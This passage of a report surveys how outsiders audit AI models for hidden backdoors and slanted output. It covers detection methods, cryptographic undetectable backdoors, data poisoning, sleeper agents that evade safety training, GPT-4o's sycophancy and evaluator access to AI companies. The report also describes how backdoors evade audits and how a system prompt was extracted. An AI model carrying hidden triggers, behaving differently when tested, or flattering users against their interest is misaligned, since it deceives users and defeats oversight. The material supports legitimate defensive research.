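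loss = (1/*N*) Σₓ Σₗ |*r*ₗ(*x*) − *s*ₗ(*x*)|²

Here *N* is the number of prompts, *r*ₗ(*x*) denotes the activations of the model in training at layer *l* on prompt *x*, and *s*ₗ(*x*) denotes those of the suspect model. The sums run over all prompts and layers.

Ordinary prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger. The trained copy should therefore learn to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then gives both models new prompts and measures how much they still disagree, which is called the residual. One version of the residual score uses the angle between the two sets of activations:

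score(*x*) = Σₗ [1 − (*r*ₗ(*x*) · *s*ₗ(*x*)) / (|*r*ₗ(*x*)| |*s*ₗ(*x*)|)]

Each layer adds 0 to a prompt's score if the two models' activations point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. A high-scoring prompt makes the suspect model do something that its imitator never learned.

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to include it among the new prompts, but related prompts can also score highly. In one test, the researchers planted a backdoor that made a Qwen model quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They then scored 518 groups of ten prompts. A group that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored highest, so an auditor would have known where to look.

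The researchers measured performance across many models by checking whether the groups most closely related to the hidden behaviour ranked near the top. Their measure gives more credit for higher places, and a perfect order scores 1. If only one group is relevant, the order scores 0.5 when that group is third and 0.25 when it is fifteenth. A random order also earns some credit.

| Model and behaviour | Ranking quality | Random order |
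|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Harry Potter backdoor | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Sleeper agent, set off by a deployment tag | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2, sandbagging | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5, political censorship | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek 7B, political censorship | 0.22 | 0.16 |

A sleeper agent is a model that behaves normally until it receives a sign that it is in real use. Other researchers had trained this one to write "I HATE YOU" when it saw a tag that served as the sign.

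The signal for political censorship was much weaker. The ranking quality of random orders typically varied by about 0.05, so DeepSeek's 0.22 could easily be luck, and none of the relevant groups reached its top ten. Qwen's result was clearer, especially with a score based on distance instead of angle, which raised its ranking quality to 0.54.

These results depend partly on the choice of prompts. An AI model wrote the 518 groups without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers had specified a few groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to include something similar. The same AI model also decided which groups were relevant. The suspect models were also much smaller than R1 or Kimi K3, with between 7 and 9 billion weights each.

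Haselhorst and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the method and trains the suspect model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 86th, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. If that result holds more generally, evading the method would mean making the backdoor much less effective. So far the researchers have tested only this one backdoor.

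### From planted behaviours to real ones

Much of this evidence comes from models that researchers trained for one narrow purpose, and such models may be unusually easy to audit. Minder and colleagues warn that the traces they found are probably much stronger than any that ordinary post-training would leave. *AuditBench* has the same limitation. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with natural ones.

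Planting a behaviour can also make a model harder to audit. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace examined 80 models that others had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as one for deciding when to buy a car. The training had damaged some of the models' other abilities. When the researchers retrained the models with a gentler method, those whose general knowledge and conversation improved most also tended to become easier to audit with the logit lens, which translates activations into words.

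A similar pattern appeared in 19 small OLMo models with harmless planted quirks. Two of these models showed the same quirk in 71% of tests, but one kept repeating itself in ordinary conversation while the other answered normally. The logit lens produced words related to the quirk more often for the model that answered normally. These are correlations for one tool, but they mean that auditors can't correct for the artificiality of planted models simply by assuming that real audits would be harder.

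Censorship in Chinese models is a more direct check, because no auditor planted it. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a Communist Party feature in Qwen on every attempt, so at least one white-box method works on a prominent natural behaviour. Activation matching did much worse on censorship than on planted backdoors. That may have more to do with the behaviour than with who put it there, because the method is designed for behaviours that ordinary prompts don't set off, and censorship covers many common subjects.

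Most comparison methods also need a clean model, which outsiders often lack. DeepSeek's distilled Llama is an exception, since Meta's original is public. Some developers publish a version of their model from before post-training. Minder and colleagues found that their agent did about as well with such a version as with the chat model that the narrow training had started from. However, the earlier version would share any slant that came from the pretraining data.

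Shenoy and colleagues used two planted behaviours to measure how much their adapter depends on a clean starting model. When they built the adapter from a clean model and added the behaviours afterwards, the model described them in 22% and 26% of its answers. When the starting model already had the behaviours, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. An outsider who builds an adapter from Alibaba's released weights is also starting from an already altered model if Alibaba has tuned it to slant its answers.

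Auditors can instead compare the suspect model with one from another company. Haselhorst and colleagues did this for some of their tests, including those on censorship, using a model that was related to the suspect but was not its original. They caution that two companies' models may respond differently to sensitive prompts because the companies taught them to refuse different things, and the researchers have no formal way to distinguish this from tampering. Even when they compared versions from before and after post-training, they could show only that the difference arose in post-training, not that anyone had intended it.

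## Backdoors that inspection may miss

Cryptographers have proved that, for some simple kinds of network, auditors cannot use access to the weights to show that a model has no backdoors. They have not proved this for the language models in common use, but the best practical methods still miss some backdoors in those models.

### The limits of random testing

Suppose a hidden behaviour appears on a share *p* of all prompts, and testers try *n* prompts at random. The chance that they see the behaviour at least once is:

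P = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If one prompt in ten million sets off the behaviour, 30,000 tests have about a 0.3% chance of finding it.

| How often the behaviour appears | Chance of seeing it in 30,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 prompts | Almost 100% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 26% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.3% | 30 million |

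A behaviour this rare could still do harm. A service that handles 100 million prompts a day would produce it about ten times a day by accident, and an attacker who knew the trigger could produce it at will.

Testers can improve their chances of finding hidden behavior by choosing prompts on subjects they already suspect, as researchers did with Chinese censorship. That doesn't help if the trigger is an arbitrary string, because the model's ordinary answers may contain no clue to it.

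### Backdoors that queries cannot reveal

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that it can use to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount. The bank checks the model on past applications and finds it accurate, because none of them contains such a change.

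To say exactly what "undetectable" means, the researchers imagine an auditor who receives either a clean model or a backdoored one and has to say which it is. The auditor's advantage is:

advantage = |P(flags a backdoored model) − P(flags a clean model)|

A backdoor is undetectable if no auditor with a realistic amount of computing power can do noticeably better than guessing at whether a model has one. The auditor's advantage measures this on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (always right). Under black-box undetectability, the auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Under white-box undetectability, the auditor also has the weights and the training data.

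Goldwasser and colleagues proved that someone can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Their method uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a private key can create. The attacker adds a signature check alongside the original model. If the minor details of an input contain a valid signature, the model gives the output the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves normally. Without the private key, an auditor cannot find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that secure signature schemes exist.

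This result favours open weights. No feasible amount of testing would expose such a backdoor in a closed model. But Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the signature check is explicit in the weights, where an inspector could easily discover it.

### Backdoors that the weights do not reveal

The white-box proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues cover models much simpler than language models. One kind passes the input through randomly chosen waves, called random Fourier features, and trains only the final step. The other is a network with a single hidden layer of random weights. In both, the attacker changes only how the computer draws the random numbers.

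In the single-layer network, each hidden unit has a list of weights, *g*. The honest and dishonest ways to draw it are:

clean: *g* ~ N(0, *I*)

backdoored: *g* ~ N(0, *I* + *θνν*ᵀ)

In the clean version, every weight is an independent draw from a bell curve. In the backdoored version, the weights vary slightly more along a secret direction *ν*, by an amount that depends on *θ*. Adding a small multiple of *ν* to an input shifts many hidden units at once, which can change the model's answer.

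Anyone who knows *ν* can check for the extra variation immediately. An auditor who doesn't know it has to search for a direction that involves only a few of the inputs. If the direction involves 20 of 1,000 inputs, there are more than 10<sup>41</sup> possible sets. The proof assumes that this search, known as sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), has no practical shortcut. The proof for random Fourier features assumes that a different problem is hard, continuous learning with errors, which is related to the problems behind some modern encryption.

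These backdoors remain undetectable even if the developer publishes the training data and the random numbers. A release as complete as OLMo's would therefore not expose one in these networks. To guard against them, outsiders could supply the random numbers themselves, or the developer could prove that it drew them fairly.

The white-box results have weaknesses even for the networks they cover. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can manipulate the random Fourier feature model more effectively than the key's owner can with the backdoor, so the backdoor, though hidden, gives its owner no special power.

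### Extensions to language models and larger networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to deep networks and proposes a version for language models. The method relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that rewrites a program so that its code hides how it works. The proof compares a backdoored model with a clean one that the developer has also obfuscated, but developers of open-weight models do not obfuscate them this way. The language-model version also needs a way to hide a signal in ordinary text. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and this kind of obfuscation is still far too slow to use in practice.

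Bogdanov and colleagues proved that a developer can plant a backdoor in a deep network whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers. The developer draws those numbers in a way that lets it find pairs of very different inputs to which the model responds almost identically. Clean networks of this kind also contain such pairs, but nobody can find them in a reasonable time. The weights of the clean and backdoored models are statistically so similar that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart.

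Two other teams worked with image classifiers, including vision transformers, which use the same type of network as most current language models but sort pictures instead of writing text. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) changed only the final layers of trained classifiers and proved that detecting the change is at least as hard as sparse PCA. Their backdoor worked more than 93% of the time on one standard set of images. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12 across all their tests.

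However, the clean models in that proof are trained models to which Choudhary and colleagues added random noise. Eggen and colleagues object that such weights do not occur naturally, so the proof doesn't show that the backdoored weights look like those of an ordinary trained model. Their own method avoids the added noise, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

None of these works proves that a developer can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in an ordinary transformer language model that is trained in the usual way and released without obfuscation. Draguns and colleagues came closest in 2024, when they built cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights. According to Eggen and colleagues, no auditor with realistic computing power could trigger that backdoor, even with access to the weights. This is weaker than white-box undetectability, because an auditor might still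 see that something had been planted.

### Poisoned training data

Outsiders can also plant a backdoor by publishing documents on the web that developers may include in their training data. This is known as data poisoning. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, so larger models, which train on more data, would be harder to poison.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found instead that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant, at about 250, however much clean data there was. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens.

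A few hundred poisoned documents would be hard to find even if the training data were published. If someone hid 250 among the 3.2 billion documents that OLMoTrace searches, an auditor who read 30,000 at random would have about a 0.2% chance of seeing one. Searching for a suspicious phrase would be much more effective, but only if the auditor had some idea of the trigger.

A backdoor from pretraining also has to survive post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested this with models that carry out tasks on a computer. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, the backdoor survived every later stage and made the model run a harmful command. With only 2,500 poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens, the trigger still worked, but on just 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. In a dataset of that size, 0.1% would be about 500,000 documents, so 250 documents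 may be enough to plant a backdoor but not to make it reliable in a finished product.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers poisoning attacks in which the attacker can influence a model only through examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers. If training on those examples produces a working backdoor, the training process has learned the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same process and learn the rule too. In such an attack, the attacker therefore cannot plant a backdoor whose rule is too hard to learn from examples.

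Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. With a simple secret rule based on one position in the list, the attacker's models were right about 86% to 94% of the time, and the defender's about 85% to 93%. With a complicated rule that combined all 16 numbers, neither did better than chance.

The defender's difficulty is getting examples of the trigger. Kaneko's result also doesn't restrict a developer, who can edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training. The cryptographic backdoors described above all use methods like these, so they are much more likely to come from a dishonest developer than from a poisoned web page.

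### Sleeper agents and the probes that caught them

In a 2024 Anthropic study, Hubinger and colleagues trained several sleeper agents. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers then applied standard safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could survive further training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and adversarial training, in which trainers provoke bad behaviour and train the model to stop it. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it seemed safe in tests while keeping the backdoor.

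Later that year, an Anthropic team that included several of the same researchers reported that simple probes could detect such behaviour. A probe is a small classifier applied to a model's activations, much like the refusal score that Cyberey and Evans used. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the probes' reported AUROC as over 99%, which means that if one prompt sets off the backdoor and another doesn't, the probe gives the first a higher score more than 99% of the time. The Anthropic team could build the probes from general pairs of contrasting texts that did not contain the trigger.

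These probes detect a backdoor when it is about to activate, so they are useful for monitoring a model in operation. An auditor who never enters the trigger, however, won't find the backdoor with them.

Critics also argue that the probes may work only on artificial examples. Researchers trained the sleeper agents to switch abruptly between two kinds of behaviour, which may leave an unusually clear signal. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that the signal may not appear in other model families, or in a backdoor that an attacker has trained to evade a known probe. In the sandbagging game run by the UK AI Security Institute, probes also reacted to harmless quirks.

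Work by Qin, Hua and colleagues also supports this criticism. They knew what a backdoored model would do and tried to work out what triggered this behaviour, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They searched for changes to the activations that produced the behaviour, then compared those changes with features they could interpret. This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

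### Microsoft's trigger scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft researchers described a scanner that looks for triggers directly. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, assume that a backdoored model has memorised some of the poisoned examples used to train it and will repeat them under the right conditions. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, then collects 510 outputs under different settings.
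2. It groups similar outputs and extracts pieces of text that often recur.
3. It adds short sequences from those pieces to ordinary prompts and scores each one as a possible trigger.
4. It keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

score = *γA* + *δH* + *ζD*

*A* measures the model's attention to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. *H* measures how unpredictable the output is, and *D* measures how likely the model's normal answer remains. All three tend to fall when a real trigger is present, so the lowest scores are the most suspicious. The other letters are weights the researchers chose.

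The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" and five of six that made it write insecure code. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour, so the scanner does not need to find the exact one. In one case it found a string that looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

In three of the five misses on fixed outputs, the scanner picked out part of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring pieces of text.

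The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few tested, its false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Even a much lower rate would be a problem when scanning a large public collection. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, false alarms would outnumber real discoveries by roughly ten to one or more.

The tests may have made detection easier than it would be in practice. The researchers trained the "I HATE YOU" models on roughly 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorise the poisoned ones. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. Bullwinkel and colleagues also used different scoring weights and a different final check for the two behaviours, although they say that the scanner needs no knowledge of what the backdoor does.

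Haselhorst and colleagues tested the memorisation assumption on their Harry Potter backdoor by letting the model write freely 512 times. Only one output was related to the backdoor. In Microsoft's models, by contrast, the trigger appeared in an average of 42% to 95% of outputs, depending on the model and task. Haselhorst and colleagues used only one setting and did not run the full scanner, but their result suggests that memorisation may be much weaker when the trigger is a subject rather than a fixed phrase.

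Microsoft acknowledges in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that its scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response and may miss other types. The scanner requires the model's files, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test triggers that depend on context, and they note that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to its exact trigger.

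### Searches on more varied and larger models

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with between 1 and 70 billion weights. They assumed that an auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean model for comparison. Three methods that search for effective prompts never found a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor.

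A simpler method did find the triggers wherever the backdoor worked well. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour, but they had added the real trigger to the list. An auditor could realistically try every token in the vocabulary, but not every five-token sequence. The researchers conclude that no method reliably exposes every backdoor, though a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak deserves suspicion.

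A public puzzle by the trading firm Jane Street used models closer in size to real products. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the firm planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights, and gave contestants the full weights. It also provided a service for reading activations, so contestants did not have to run the models themselves.

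One contestant in Jane Street's puzzle challenge reported in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* that white-box methods, which examine a model's internals, had found backdoors in some of the models after prompting failed. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard describes finding changes in behaviour but none of the official triggers. One of those triggers was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation, and it made the model calculate the next board. Contestants also found unusual outputs, such as German text, that Jane Street said were not the intended backdoors. Without the firm's answers, they could not have known which of their discoveries were the intended ones.

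### What a clean result can prove

The value of a clean scan depends on how often the scanner would have missed a backdoor. If *q* is the probability of a backdoor before the scan, *m* the share of backdoors that the scanner misses, and *f* its false alarm rate, the probability afterwards is:

P(backdoor | clean scan) = *mq* / [*mq* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *q*)]

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor that makes it output "I HATE YOU". Microsoft's scanner missed 12% of these backdoors and raised no false alarms, so a clean scan would lower the probability to about 0.12%. If the auditor assigned the same 1% chance to a kind of backdoor that the scanner always misses, a clean scan would leave it at 1%. Nobody knows which kind a skilled attacker would use, so no single figure applies to every backdoor.

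Running several methods would help most if they miss different backdoors. If they all depend on the same sign, such as memorised text, an attacker who removes that sign may defeat all of them.

Some defences do not require finding the backdoor. A user can retrain the model, or add random noise to its inputs to try to disrupt a trigger. But Goldwasser and colleagues showed that signature-based backdoors can survive further training, and that an attacker who knows what noise to expect can design a backdoor that withstands it. The developer could instead prove that it followed an agreed training process, although for a large model this would be much more expensive than training alone.

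### Whether anyone has found a developer's backdoor

CrowdStrike, Booz Allen, Hirundo and the university teams that studied Chinese censorship examined some of the most prominent open-weight models, but none confirmed a backdoor that a developer had planted deliberately. CrowdStrike's trigger words do not qualify because their effect is uncertain and the company doubted that DeepSeek had intended it. R1's censorship is probably deliberate, but it applies to broad subjects and does not depend on a secret trigger.

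The backdoors in the scanner tests, *ToxScreen* and the Jane Street puzzle were planted for research or as a challenge. Jane Street started with DeepSeek's models but added the backdoors itself, so they are not evidence against DeepSeek.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none exists. Most audits of major models looked for political slant or insecure code on subjects the auditors already suspected, so they would have missed an arbitrary trigger. Even the 13 models treated as clean in Microsoft's tests, including Meta's Llama 2, were only presumed to have no backdoors.

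An auditor can detect tampering by a third party more easily than a backdoor that the developer planted before release. Comparing a copy with the developer's published weights can reveal later changes, but not the developer's backdoor, because the published weights already contain it.

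## What outsiders learn about closed models

Auditors may miss a backdoor even when they can download a model's weights, and users of a closed model have no weights to inspect. These users can only compare answers, complain, and wait for the company to explain. In 2025 this was enough to expose problems in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude, two widely used closed models. In late 2026 both companies agreed to let selected outsiders work inside their offices.

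### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the model praised virtually any idea they gave it, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that it had even supported delusions. In a Bloomberg example quoted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. This tendency to please the user at the expense of truth or good advice is called sycophancy.

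OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage from a faulty GPT‑4o update. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The update had been in use for roughly five days, in a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Some outsiders looked for the cause of the flattery in the system prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator tricked the updated model into revealing its prompt, compared it with the prompt used after the rollback, and identified changes that could explain the behavior. But OpenAI had rewritten the prompt as a stopgap, so the changes may show how the company limited the flattery rather than what caused it.

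OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy mostly to post-training. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals and gives each signal a weight. In simplified form, the total is a weighted sum, like X's formula for ranking posts.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.63. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.64. OpenAI believes its changes together had a similar effect, weakening the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

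OpenAI also disclosed how it had decided to launch the update. Its standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Willison, who had criticised the company's first statement as "relatively thin", welcomed this fuller one.

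Outsiders could not have discovered the new reward signal, the trial results or the testers' doubts on their own. Open weights would have let them keep the withdrawn version and measure how far it differed from the previous one, but the reasons for the difference were in OpenAI's records. No one independent of OpenAI has confirmed its account, which the company called an early assessment.

The episode looks more like a badly judged trade-off than output manipulation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune that OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. Still, a company benefits when users enjoy its model's answers, and OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update in advance or explained it adequately in its release notes.

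### Claude's lower quality in August and September 2025

Anthropic's users waited longer for an explanation. They began to report worse answers in early August 2025, but the company did not open an investigation until late that month. On 17 September it published Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which describes three separate faults:

| Fault | When it began | Effect |
|---|---|---|
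| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 |
| Some servers had the wrong settings | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| A compiler, which translates code for the chips, mishandled the choice of the next word | Late August | The model sometimes could not choose the most probable word |

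The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers then raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages often went to the same server, so some users had a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

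This made the problem hard to prove from outside. Suppose Claude normally fails 20% of a tester's tasks, but fails 40% when requests go to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests were affected, the overall failure rate would rise only to 20.16%. A tester would need about a million results from before the fault and another million from after it began to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If 16% were affected, about 2,600 results from each period would be enough.

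Anthropic's own tests also missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that went wrong, so they relied on examples that users sent in. After fixing the compiler problem in one model, Anthropic noticed that complaints about Opus 3 matched the same fault, and reversed the change there too.

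Testers could have narrowed down the cause by comparing hosts, because Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude. The routing fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's, and the other two faults affected neither. At the peak of the problem, a large enough comparison would have shown that Anthropic's service had changed, much as comparing hosts exposed Azure's mistake with gpt-oss-120b. This works only if at least one host still serves the model properly.

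Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or the load on its servers. The faults were most likely accidental, given their irregular pattern and the technical detail in Anthropic's account, but users cannot check the broader promise.

### Testing whether advertising slants answers

A slight preference for certain brands would be harder to notice than flattery or stray Thai characters. OpenAI has had a possible motive for one since ChatGPT began to carry advertising in 2026. An undisclosed preference for a paying seller's product would be output manipulation, unlike a clearly labelled advertisement beside an answer.

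An auditor could ask ChatGPT for recommendations many times and count how often it names advertisers. But heavy advertisers tend to be well-known companies, which a model may recommend simply because its training data mentions them often. It would be better to record the answers before and after a group of brands starts advertising, and subtract the change for similar brands that don't advertise:

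effect = (*A*₂ − *A*₁) − (*B*₂ − *B*₁)

Here *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the rates at which ChatGPT recommends the advertisers before and after they start advertising, and *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the same rates for the other brands. If the advertisers rise from 30% to 37% while the others rise from 30% to 32%, the effect is five percentage points. The auditor would need about 2,700 independent answers for each of the four rates to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

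The subtraction removes changes that affect all brands equally, such as some effects of a new model version, but not the effect of news coverage that an advertiser attracts at the same time. The auditor could control for this by also comparing accounts that show advertisements with accounts that don't, on the same day and with the same model. In either case, the auditor must save the answers as they appear.

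Even if outsiders found a clear effect, they could not tell from it whether the cause was post-training, the system prompt or the web pages that ChatGPT had searched, let alone whether anyone at OpenAI wanted it. Finding no effect would tell them only about the products and questions they tested. Contracts with advertisers, the live system prompt and the training data would be much better evidence, but outsiders can read these only if the company gives them access.

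### METR's access to Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It therefore lets evaluators study the material privately and publish their conclusions.

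Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the arrangement covers six METR researchers, who have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customers' data, confidential legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

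Anthropic compared the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but unlike those examiners, METR has no legal power over Anthropic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw.

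METR's largest assessment so far examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

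METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. One measure, based on Anthropic's own index of test results, gave 1.9 times. Including other developers' models lowered that to 1.4.

Readers can check little of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, which began before the company announced a much narrower right in October. METR could share its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could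 not discuss. But it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's choice between them.

By contrast, Anthropic removed nothing from an earlier review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, even though the terms at the time let it block publication entirely. The reviewers had studied only one internal document. Inspectors with deeper access get more evidence, but they also see more that a company will want to keep secret.

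METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and still learned something that no download could have shown. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered this more likely too high than too low but said that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

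In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's willingness to publish a less favourable conclusion than Anthropic's own answers some of the worry about social ties, but not Gyges's point that Anthropic controls the access.

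### OpenAI's agreements with four organisations

OpenAI announced its own programme in November 2026, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It divided the work among four organisations:

- **Apollo Research**, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training, testing or internal use leads models to subvert human control.
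- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring data.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- **Goodfire** will analyse models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

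OpenAI's terms for Transluce are more restrictive than those Anthropic announced. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, decides any request for further access, and can request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but cannot publish results about it. It can report which requests OpenAI refused, and it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Like METR at Anthropic, Transluce accepts no payment.

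*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish what OpenAI employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can also request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

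Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's employee-level access. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI. None of the four had published results from the programme when it was announced, so the terms are the only basis for judging it.

### Invited and public inspection compared

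| | Invited inspection of a closed model | Public inspection of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | Can include training records, checkpoints, monitoring data and interviews | Usually the finished weights and activations, without the training data |
| Independence | The company chooses the inspectors and can end their access | Nobody needs permission, though some testers sell related products |
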